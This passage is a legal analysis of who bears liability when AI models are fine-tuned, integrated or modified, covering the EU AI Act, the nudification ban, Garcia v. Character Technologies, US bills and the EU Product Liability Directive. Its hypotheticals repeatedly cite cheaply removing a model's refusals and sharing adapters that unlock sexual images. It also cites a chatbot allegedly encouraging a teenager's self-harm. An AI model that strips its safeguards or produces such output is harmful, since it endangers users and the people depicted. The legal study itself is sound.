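Fine-tuning makes more difference if the employer bought a purpose-built screening tool instead.

| What the employer does | Provider of A's original model | Provider of the high-risk system |
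|---|---|---|
| Uses D's chatbot to find discriminatory wording in job adverts | A | Nobody, because the use isn't high-risk |
| Makes D's chatbot rank applicants, against D's terms | A | Employer |
| Does the same after fine-tuning the model | A | Employer |
| Uses a vendor's screening tool as intended | A | Vendor |
| Retrains the vendor's tool in an unforeseen way that affects its compliance | A | Employer |

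In the last row, a small amount of training can shift every duty for the system from the vendor to the employer, but the duties for A's model do not change hands.

Many employers will use a chatbot less formally. Recruiters might ask it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees, then do the ranking themselves. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the employer a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. According to Mayer Brown's account of the draft guidelines, pointing a recruiter to relevant data can count as a preparatory task, which the Act exempts, but making a specific recommendation or evaluation does not. An employer could therefore become a provider if a recruiter adds "and tell me which one is best" to a prompt.

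### The postponed dates

None of the Article 25 rules apply yet. The European Union postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of product-safety law.

A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. An employer that starts using its screening tool in November 2027 could avoid the rules for years. Replacing A's model with a newer one might end the exemption, but the amendments don't specify how large the design change must be.

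For industrial machinery, the Omnibus moved most of the requirements into separate machinery law. The Commission has to add rules on risk management, quality management and incident reporting to that law by August 2028, but it doesn't have to carry over Article 25. If D's maintenance assistant were a safety component of a machine, A's duty to help D might therefore depend on the rules the Commission writes.

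### The ban on sexual images made without consent

One part of the Omnibus already applies. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that, without an identifiable person's explicit consent, generate realistic images, video or audio of that person's intimate parts or sexual activity. Earlier in the year, there was an outcry after users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

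A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A provider breaks it by marketing a system intended for that purpose. A provider also breaks it by marketing a system with an innocent purpose if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

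If a company publishes the weights of a general image model and other people fine-tune it to undress women in photographs, the company has a strong argument that the ban doesn't apply to weights alone, because the ban covers only systems. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI generated content* describes a similar distinction between open-source systems and open-source components, such as models, in the Commission's guidelines on labelling AI content. The counterargument is that the Omnibus's recital on the ban lists data cleaning and refusal training, which developers do to models, among the possible safeguards. But a recital can't extend the ban to things that aren't systems. If the company also supplies a program with an interface for running the model, or offers the model on a website, it has marketed a system and the ban can apply. An open-source licence wouldn't exempt the company,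 since the recital discusses open-source releases as one way of distributing a system.

Whether the company needs adequate safeguards also depends on how much modification is required to produce the images. It needs them if anyone can produce the images by uploading a photograph and typing a sentence, and probably also if users can switch off a filter by deleting a line of code. Fine-tuning is harder to classify. It changes the weights and requires suitable training images, which favours calling it a significant modification. But once somebody has shared an adapter that produces such images, other people can load it in minutes without training anything.

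Compute would be a poor test of whether fine-tuning is a "significant technical modification". The Commission treats almost all fine-tuning as using too little compute to make the modifier a provider of the model. If it applied the same threshold here, almost no fine-tuning would count as significant, and the original developer would have to guard against nearly all of it.

A more sensible test would be whether the modification adds an ability or unlocks one the model already had. If the company removed sexual images from its training data and somebody spent weeks training the model on anatomy, the modification looks significant. If the model could already make such images and a small adapter only removed its refusals, the company should have foreseen the result. The text doesn't prescribe this test, but it refers to the system's training and capabilities.

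A company covered by the ban has to take only reasonable measures. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. If someone gets around the safeguards, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. A website operator can block users and update its filter. The publisher of an open system has to take most of its measures before release, probably by cleaning the training data.

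The ban more clearly covers someone who packages the fine-tuned model as an undressing app, because undressing people in images is the app's intended purpose. Someone who publishes only the adapter could argue, like the original developer, that it isn't a system. A private individual who combines the adapter with the model at home isn't a deployer, since the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The original developer, the adapter's publisher and the home user could therefore all fall outside the ban, although criminal law may still apply to them.

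Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for members of the European Parliament on 200 websites that host sexual deepfakes or similar material. They found that about one in six of the women members were depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. They recommend that the EU's ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent also cover the misuse of open-weight models. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final guidelines could settle whether loading a ready-made adapter is a significant technical modification, but they can't reclassify a model as a system.

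## Garcia v. Character Technologies: the model supplier as maker of a component

The EU's AI Act mostly leaves compensation to other laws. In the United States, compensation is usually a matter of state tort law, which has long had a rule for companies that make parts for other companies' products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit proceed on the theory that Google had supplied such a part to the maker of a companion chatbot.

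Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. For about ten months he had been using Character Technologies' app, Character.AI, in which people chat with fictional characters. Garcia alleged that her son had become addicted to the app, that its designers had made the characters seem human, and that she would have stopped him using it if she had known the dangers. The defendants denied the claims.

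### Google's alleged part in the model

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the case continue and set out Garcia's account. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model trained on human dialogue and stories. They wanted to release it publicly in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had also warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. Google still encouraged the two men to stay and keep developing the technology. They allegedly began work on their start-up before leaving Google in November 2021.

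Garcia alleged that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google". She made the allegation "on information and belief", a lawyer's phrase for something a claimant believes but can't yet prove. In May 2023 Google's cloud business began supplying Character Technologies with the specialised chips that ran its model. In August 2024, six months after Sewell's death, the start-up announced a $2.7 billion deal that licensed its model to Google, and Google rehired both founders. Because the licence ran from the start-up to Google, it isn't evidence that Google supplied the original model.

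Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that Garcia had not identified any proprietary Google component in it. After the ruling, a spokesperson told Law360 that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

### When a component maker has to pay

The rule comes from section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute. Restatements bind nobody until a court adopts them, as the Tennessee Supreme Court's *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) did with this section. The text, which The Florida Bar has reproduced, applies to businesses that sell "or otherwise" distribute components. A supplier is liable for harm done by the finished product in either of two situations:

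- the component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm;
- the supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

If a crane collapses because a bolt contained bad steel, the bolt's maker is liable. If the bolt was sound but too small for the crane, only the crane's maker is liable, unless the bolt maker's engineers helped design the joint. Under SB 53, by contrast, the issue is whether a model materially contributed to the harm, and a sound bolt can contribute a great deal to an accident without its maker being liable.

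Courts don't treat every conversation with a customer as participation. The National Law Review describes a ruling under Ohio law in favour of a company that made a vehicle part, even though it had joined discussions about the finished product. A Florida federal court likewise held that designing car seats with the carmaker wasn't enough to count as substantial participation, since most components have to fit the product they go into.

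A supplier can also argue that someone substantially changed its product after the sale. New Mexico's model jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Strict products liability; component part*, covers a component that is substantially unchanged or in a condition in which the supplier could reasonably have expected people to use it. A substantial change can excuse the supplier only if the change was a cause of the harm.

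States disagree about modifications that a supplier could foresee. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the altered design, even though the manufacturer had known what its customer was doing. The same court decided in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard.

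### What the judge decided

Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the claim against Google as a component maker. At that stage, a court has to treat the claimant's allegations as true and decide whether they amount to a plausible claim. She therefore found only that Garcia had alleged enough to try to prove that Google had built part of Character.AI.

Part of the order favours developers. Conway reasoned that Google had supplied no component if Garcia meant only that the start-up had used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. Conway cited a case in which makers of generic drugs had copied the wording of a brand-name drug's label, which didn't mean the brand-name companies had supplied a part of the generic drug. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and development, and Conway considered that sufficient.

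On participation, Conway relied on the allegation that the app couldn't have existed without Google's cloud services and chips. This is the weakest part of her reasoning, because supplying the chips that run a model is different from deciding how to build the model into an app for teenagers. The app also needed electricity, but that doesn't mean the electricity supplier took part in designing it. In a separate ruling on aiding and abetting, Conway noted that Google had tailored its services to the start-up's needs. That makes the relationship closer than an ordinary supplier's, but it doesn't show that Google helped decide how the characters would talk.

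Conway identified the alleged defect as the model's human-like nature once it was inside the app. She applied the second branch of the rule, on participation, and didn't decide whether the model was itself defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical commentary by law professor Goldman, suggests that the heartbreaking facts, the novelty of the technology and Conway's uncertainty affected the result.

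Conway's other rulings also matter to companies that supply models. She treated the app as a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from its design, not from ideas or expressions in the conversations. Garcia's examples of bad design included missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering. The app's maker controls the first two, and only the third could plausibly come from the model, so under this ruling most design claims would be against the app's maker. Conway also wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the model's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. If a later court did so, claims against model suppliers would be much harder to win.

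The aiding and abetting claim required Google to have actually known of the wrongdoing. Conway thought Garcia could plausibly establish this through internal Google research on LaMDA's dangers. Suppose company A's pre-release tests show that its model encourages self-harm, and A then gives tailored help to a company building a companion app. A victim's lawyers could likewise use those test results as evidence of what A knew.

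The component ruling doesn't bind other courts because it came from a district court, though Garcia's lawyer told Law360 that it was "historic". The case never reached trial. Character.AI and Google reportedly agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, which left undecided whether any Google model was in the app, whether supplying cloud services counts as participation, and whether the model's manner of speaking was a defect that contributed to Sewell's death.

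### Company A publishes weights, or sends engineers

Suppose D builds its agent on weights that A has published. A might quote the order's remark about technology that Google had made public, but this helps A less than it seems to. The remark concerned *similar* technology. A company that reads A's research papers and trains its own model has copied an idea, like the generic drug makers with the label. D has put A's actual weights into its product, and section 5 covers those who distribute components as well as those who sell them. (E, which distilled a small model from A's outputs, is closer to the drug makers, because its product contains none of A's weights.)

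The worker who lost a hand because D's maintenance agent retrieved an outdated manual would probably still fail in a section 5 claim against A. The model correctly passed on the manual's contents, so it wasn't defective, and A had no part in choosing the documents.

The result could change if A's engineers had helped D build the agent. If they had set up the document search and nobody had made it check for newer manuals, A would have substantially participated in an integration that made the product defective, and would owe compensation even though its model worked perfectly.

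| A's involvement | What goes wrong | Is A liable under section 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes research, and D trains its own model | D's model gives dangerous advice | No, because A supplied no component |
| Publishes weights | D's agent uses an outdated manual | Probably not |
| Publishes weights | The unaltered model urges a distressed user to harm himself | Possibly, if a court considers the model defective in itself |
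| Answers D's technical questions | D's agent uses an outdated manual | Probably not |
| Helps design D's document search | D's agent uses an outdated manual | Probably |

Many arrangements fall between the last two rows. A might fine-tune its model on D's data, write the system prompt, or advise D on which tools to connect. Writing the prompt that turns a general model into a companion for teenagers looks like participating in the design, while making sure the model accepts D's file format looks more like a supplier making a seat fit a particular car.

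The rule has the awkward effect of exposing A to more liability if it sends engineers to make D's agent safer than if it publishes its weights and offers no support. Read literally, section 5 doesn't require that A gave bad advice, only that A took part in the integration and that the integration made the product defective. If A is cautious, it might therefore offer its customers only general documentation.

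B removed the refusals from its version, so A can raise the modification defence. B's change was substantial and was a cause of any harm that the refusals would have prevented. Under New York's safety-gate ruling, A has a strong defence to a claim about the altered design but may need to warn people that the refusals are easy to remove. In a state that follows New Mexico's wording, a victim could reply that A reasonably expected people to use its weights in altered form. A victim might also argue that a safeguard that costs $100 to remove was defective when A released it. The victim would then need to identify a better safeguard that A could have used, most obviously filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

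Conway's ruling on negligence does not fit open weights well. She held that the defendants had a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control it. Since A has little control once the weights are public, a negligence claim would have to focus on what A did before releasing them.

### Whether a model is like a raw material

Courts seldom hold suppliers of raw materials liable, according to Fischer (2002). One argument for sparing them is the cost of information. A steel mill sells to thousands of factories, and studying every factory's product to write warnings for its users could cost more than the steel is worth. Each factory already knows what it is making. A has the same difficulty with the people who download its weights. D knows that its agent will advise workers standing beside machinery, but A doesn't.

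Fischer mentions an exception for contaminated materials. The previous Restatement suggests that a seller of raw coffee beans containing arsenic would be liable for the poisoning, since arsenic is dangerous whatever kind of coffee the buyer makes. Similarly, a model that encourages suicide when a user expresses despair is dangerous in a homework tutor, an airline's help desk or a companion app. A can test for that behaviour more cheaply than all its customers can, so in this case the argument about the cost of information favours holding A responsible.

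The defect alleged in *Garcia*, the characters' human way of talking, is harder to classify. That trait is useful in software for novelists and dangerous mainly when a lonely teenager may take the character for a friend. The danger depends on the audience and the setting, and the app's maker chose both, so there is a good case for holding it responsible. But a companion app sells mostly conversation, so the model, unlike a bolt in a crane, may produce nearly everything the user sees.

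An investigator could test the unaltered model in several ordinary settings outside the app. If the harmful behaviour appears in most of them, the model itself looks defective. If it appears only with the app's character descriptions, the problem is in how the app integrates the model. Emergent misalignment would complicate this test, because a model could pass it and still contain the pattern that later training on bad advice strengthens.

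The comparison with raw materials is weakest for closed models, because the original developer can still change the model or end a customer's access, whereas a steel mill loses control of its steel on delivery.

### The AI LEAD Act's modification rule

In September 2025 Garcia (2025) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee and criticised chatbots whose memory captures a psychiatric profile of the children who use them. Later that month Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. The bill's findings refer to teenagers who died after chatbots exploited them.

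The bill would allow claims against a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a product so defective that it was unreasonably dangerous. It defines an AI system broadly enough to cover a model inside other software. A victim of D's agent could apparently sue both A, as the model's developer, and D, as the agent's developer, without having to prove that A had helped D. The victim would still have to show that something was wrong with A's model, or with A's warnings or promises about it.

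Under the bill, a deployer (anyone who uses or operates the system for themselves or others) becomes liable as a developer if it makes a "substantial modification" to the product. This means a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated and that alters the product's purpose, use, function or design. Changes that only reduce risk don't count. The original developer is excused only from strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, and only for harm "solely caused" by the modification.

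The word "solely" makes this defence much narrower than New Mexico's, which a supplier can raise when the change was *a* cause of the harm. If B's version explains how to make a weapon, A could hardly claim that B's modification was the sole cause of the harm, because B removed the refusals but A's training supplied the knowledge. Even if it could, a victim might still sue A for careless design.

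A might not be able to use that argument. Developers of open-weight models know that people will remove the refusals, so A probably "reasonably anticipated" B's change, which would mean it isn't a substantial modification. Forbidding the change in the licence wouldn't help, on the natural reading, because a substantial modification has to be both unauthorised and unanticipated. B would probably not escape liability either, because the bill counts anyone who designs a product as a developer, and its definition of design includes fine-tuning.

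The bill therefore leaves responsibility with the original developer only when the modification is predictable. That gives A a reason to prepare for predictable modifications, but A also carries the most risk for the abuse it finds hardest to stop after publishing weights. The New York court took the opposite view of the safety gate.

Under another provision, if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed, and can then try to recover the money from the developer. For example, if a defect in Kimi K2.5 survived in Cursor's Composer 2 and harmed a customer, and an American court had no jurisdiction over Moonshot, Cursor might owe Moonshot's share. A company choosing a base model would have to consider whether the model's developer could be sued and could pay. The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable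 if they unreasonably limited a developer's liability.

PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, still listed the bill as introduced at the end of August 2026.

### Other federal proposals in 2026

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks both argue that liability under current law would work better than new rules. But she found few precedents on whether the developer or the user of an AI agent should pay. That makes an early ruling like *Garcia* more influential than its legal status would suggest.

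Several members of Congress want to settle the matter by statute. In March 2026, Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) described a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act, which would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. In September, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were debating whether the commerce secretary should have the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps against harm. That power would help regulators more directly than victims. 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), a summary of the same story, reported that President Trump had hinted he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI.

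At a Senate hearing on 30 September about AI agents that break into other organisations' computers, the law professor Paul Ohm said that state tort law could already provide a basis for holding companies liable but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The next day, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main federal law against hacking, according to 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026). An agent's operator would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. The developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards.

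For D's agent, much would depend on whether the "developer" is A, which trained the model, or D, which built the agent around it. If the term could cover either, A would find it hard to deny knowing that a leading model can hack, and a case against A would depend mainly on its safeguards.

On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue the developers of AI agents. A third party, such as a company whose network an agent has broken into, has no contract with the developer and has never accepted its terms of use.

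The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that hasn't become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

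## The EU Product Liability Directive: modified products and defective components

The EU has already settled some of the questions that Congress is debating. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and applies to products put on the EU market from 9 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 moved the start one day earlier.) Under the Directive, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

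The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) covers software, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. Lawyers had disagreed about whether the old law did. The new Directive's recitals list AI systems as an example of software, and exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, and "mere source code". They don't mention model weights, but Hacker and Holweg take the Directive to cover models as well as systems. Weights also fit the definition of a component, which is any tangible or intangible item integrated into a product or connected to it.

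### Injuries, losses and national laws

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for work or for data used professionally. Each country decides whether to compensate pain and suffering. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that claimants will no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage.

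The Directive covers the worker who lost a hand because of D's maintenance agent, because the restriction on professional use applies to property and data, not to injuries. The women whom a biased screening tool ranked below equally qualified men would have to rely on other law, because discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss don't by themselves give rise to a claim under the Directive.

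The directive requires governments to write its rules into national law by 9 December. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve other countries had published drafts, and the remaining twelve had not. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky reported that the Austrian parliament still had no government bill on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person will generally have to rely on the existing national rules, because a directive doesn't by itself give one private party a claim against another.

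Products that were on the market before the start date stay under the 1985 law. If A published its weights in summer 2026 and D launches an app built on them in 2027, the new rules cover D's app, but A could argue that only the old rules apply to its component. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules.

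### Makers of products, makers of components, and modifiers

The company that makes a product is liable for the whole product, including any defective component that it built in or allowed someone else to build in. The component's maker is liable too if the component made the product defective. D therefore can't avoid liability to an injured customer by blaming A's model.

Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially or puts it into commercial use, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. The rule does not cover someone who fine-tunes a model at home for private use.

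Article 4(18) defines a substantial modification in two ways. If product-safety law already has a test for the product in question, that test applies. If it has none, a modification is substantial when it meets both of these conditions:

- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee the change;
- it makes the product riskier, or dangerous in a new or different way.

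The condition about foresight could allow B to avoid liability. Suppose B removes the refusals from A's model and sells the result. If A's risk assessment predicted this change, as a good assessment of an open-weight model should, the change would not be substantial under the fallback test. The relevant recital describes a broader test that doesn't mention foresight, but a recital can't override an article. B would probably be liable anyway if it sold the model under its own name, because the Directive treats anyone who puts their name or trademark on a product as its manufacturer.

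### An electric shock

Suppose B instead uses its $100 to train A's model on household repair manuals. B sells the result to D, which puts it in a phone app that guides people through repairs. A woman follows the app's instructions for replacing a light switch and gets a severe electric shock.

The fault may have been in A's weights, if the original model confuses the live and neutral wires in older houses and B's training left that error in place. D is then liable for the app, and A for the defective component. B also supplied a defective model, but a modifier has a defence if it proves that the defect relates to "a part of the product not affected by the modification". That defence is easy to apply to a refurbished washing machine with a new motor and a faulty door. It is harder to apply to fine-tuning, which may alter weights throughout a model, and nobody can point to the part that holds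 the facts about wiring. B's best argument is that "part" should mean a behaviour, and that A's original made the same mistake just as often, but the Directive doesn't say whether that is enough.

The error might instead come from a mislabelled diagram in B's manuals. B and D are then liable. A avoids liability if it can prove that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model, which it could do by asking an unmodified copy the same wiring questions.

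Hacker and Holweg would hold only the modifier liable, as between the two model developers, if the unmodified model doesn't produce the harmful output with statistical significance. That standard suits common errors better than rare ones. If A's model gives a deadly answer once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of missing it:

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

A clean test result should therefore carry little weight unless the test was large enough to find an error of the relevant frequency.

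The harm might also occur when neither the model nor the app is faulty by itself. B's version might correctly tell users to switch off the power, but only at the end of a long answer, while D's app shows only the first few lines. D is liable because the finished app is unsafe. A and B can use a defence for component makers, which applies when the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. The woman could reply that the model was defective too. A court assessing a product's safety must consider the effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, and phone apps often cut off long answers.

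| Source of the fault | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's weights | Liable | Liable, unless its training left the faulty part unaffected | Liable |
| B's training data | Not liable, if the original was probably sound | Liable | Liable |
| The way the app displays a correct answer | Probably not liable | Probably not liable | Liable |

D could make the obvious objection that its app only gave the woman wrong information, and that information isn't a product. The objection should probably fail, because the recital's examples are files such as e-books, whose content somebody wrote in advance, while D's app produced the instructions by running software.

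The worker's case has the same result as the display problem. D would probably have to pay because it built an agent that relied on an outdated manual. Hacker and Holweg conclude that the original developer owes nothing in such a case if it no longer controls the model and gave adequate instructions. The Directive also lacks an equivalent of the American rule that can make a component supplier liable for helping to design the finished product. If A sent engineers to improve D's document search, that alone would not make A liable under the Directive, though A might still be liable for negligence under national law.

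### Dividing the bill

If several companies are liable for the same injury, the woman can recover the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law, and the Directive gives no formula for the split. If A's original gave a dangerous answer to 1% of wiring questions and B's version did so for 4%, a court might attribute three quarters of the risk to B's training, though it isn't required to calculate it that way.

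A small software company can get a customer to agree not to seek repayment from it for a defective component. B could negotiate such a term with D, but A is too large to qualify. The agreement doesn't affect the injured person's rights, and neither does an "as is" model licence like the one for Kimi K2.5.

If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative can be liable as well. The Directive defines an authorised representative as someone with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer. This definition appears to cover the representatives that non-EU developers of general-purpose models must appoint under the AI Act. Those representatives may not expect to have to pay for injuries.

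### Updates, licences and control

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from something still within its control: software, a connected digital service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. The manufacturer is in control if it can supply updates, or if it "authorises or consents to" what somebody else does to the product.

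If A runs a closed model on its own servers, it can change the model at any time. If A installs a new version that gives worse advice about wiring, it can't defend itself by pointing out that the old version was safe when D launched the app. The same applies to D, because it can update its app. The Product Liability Directive does not impose a general duty to provide updates, but a company that could have supplied a necessary safety update and didn't may be liable for the resulting harm.

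Published weights are different because A can release a corrected version but can't install it on anyone's computer. Under the recitals, a manufacturer would not be liable when installation is beyond its control, for example because the owner ignores an update. On that reasoning, A would have a good argument against liability if it had published a correction that D never used.

The words "authorises or consents to" are a bigger problem for A. An open licence gives everyone permission to modify the model, and the definition of control expressly includes substantial modifications. Read literally, the definition puts B's fine-tuning within A's control. B would then not count as a manufacturer under Article 8(2), and A couldn't argue that the defect arose later.

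There are reasons to doubt that result, which would make A answerable for the work of thousands of strangers. According to the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. Permission in a licence goes further, but the recitals' examples involve closer relationships, such as an appliance maker that agrees to let another company supply its updates. A doesn't approve any particular version by granting a licence to everybody. A court could reasonably require A to have endorsed B's version, or at least to have known about it, before treating that version as within A's control. A could strengthen its position by using a licence that forbids removing safeguards.

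Products that keep learning also fit these rules awkwardly. The recitals hold a manufacturer responsible if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. When continuous learning substantially modifies a product, they treat the modified version as going on the market at the time of the change. This matters partly because a claim normally expires ten years after a product goes on the market, so a substantial modification starts a new period. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) criticises EU product-safety rules for treating modification as a single event when an AI agent may adapt continuously. If a company retrains its model daily, a court may struggle to identify when small changes added up to a substantial one.

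Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew. Researchers have published many experiments on emergent misalignment, so a modifier could hardly claim now that nobody knew narrow training might change a model's behaviour elsewhere. Finland doesn't allow this defence at all, according to Lanphear and colleagues.

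Victims of deliberate misuse would have a weaker claim. If a criminal uses B's version to make a weapon, the victims would first have to show that the model was defective. A court deciding this has to consider reasonably foreseeable use, which the recitals describe as including some careless misuse and "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Making a weapon is predictable in the sense that somebody may try it, but it isn't lawful. If the victims did prove a defect, A's liability wouldn't be reduced merely because the criminal also contributed to the harm. The Directive is much better suited to an accident with a repair app than to the catastrophes that SB 1047 and SB 53 address.

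### Free and open-source models

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a university publishes a model for free and D builds it into the repair app, the woman can claim from D but not from the university. D can't use the Directive to recover the money from the university either. The European Parliament and Council made this exception to avoid discouraging research, and it leaves the company that makes money from the software to pay the compensation.

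It is less clear whether A qualifies, because a business can supply a product commercially without charging for it, and the recitals give the example of products given out in a sponsoring campaign. The recitals treat software as commercial if its supplier asks for a price, or for personal data that it will use for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. A could point out that it asks for neither. An injured person could reply that A gives its weights away to attract customers to its paid services, which is a commercial purpose.

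A would also have to show that its release is open source in the required sense. The recitals describe software with openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, copy, study, change and distribute it. A company that publishes weights but keeps its training code and data private doesn't obviously meet that description. A licence that forbids removing safeguards would help A on the issue of control but count against it here.

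The exemption depends on how each party supplies its own software. A hobbyist who uploads a free adapter for A's model is probably exempt, even if A is a business. If D puts that adapter in its app, D is liable for any defect in the adapter. E is the manufacturer of its distilled model, and A is unlikely to count as a component maker for that model because E copied none of A's weights.

### Why Hacker and Holweg want one test

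B and C did too little training to become providers under the AI Act's one-third rule. The Directive has no compute threshold, so either can still be a manufacturer if its training made the model more dangerous.

Hacker and Holweg want the two laws to match, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the Directive. They start from the rule that product-safety law determines which modifications are substantial. One candidate is the General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products. Its test depends on whether the change was foreseen in the original risk assessment, whether it altered or increased the hazard, and whether someone other than the consumer made it. But Hacker and Holweg regard the AI Act as the more specific safety law, and more specific laws normally take precedence. They also argue that it makes no sense to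 use one concept of modification for AI in consumer products and another for all other AI.

Their proposal would be simpler for companies, but the legal argument has a gap. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification depends on what the provider foresaw in its initial conformity assessment, and only high-risk systems undergo one. Neither A's model nor D's repair app would have undergone one, so the definition as written can't be applied to them. That leaves the consumer-product test or the Directive's own fallback.

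EU safety laws also differ in how they define "substantial modification". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) compares several definitions. For machinery, an unplanned change is substantial if it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. For products with digital elements, a change is substantial if it affects compliance with cybersecurity rules or alters the product's intended purpose. The Directive refers to the safety rules relevant to the product, so D's maintenance assistant might fall under the machinery test while its office chatbot falls under another.

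The greater danger of alignment is that a court might apply it in reverse and decide that a company can't be a manufacturer if it isn't a provider. Under the Commission's one-third rule, that would excuse almost every modifier. Hacker and Holweg don't intend this. Their test for provider status combines compute with a review of the likely consequences, so it would catch many dangerous modifications that use little compute. They also acknowledge that a modifier may be liable as a manufacturer without being a provider, which is hard to reconcile with the "one-to-one mapping" they propose elsewhere.

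There is a good reason for the laws to differ. Every provider has to pay for documentation and testing, even if its model never hurts anyone, so a high threshold protects many harmless small businesses. A manufacturer owes compensation only when a defective product has injured somebody, so, apart from insurance, a lower threshold for liability costs careful modifiers much less.

### When the victim can't tell whose part failed

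As long as D is still in business, the woman who got the electric shock doesn't need to know whether A, B or D made the mistake. If she proves that the app was defective and that the defect caused her injury, D is liable whichever part was at fault.

The court must also order D to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible. D may have to compile new documents from existing records, and the court can require D to present the evidence in a form she can understand. If D fails to disclose what it should, the court presumes that the app was defective.

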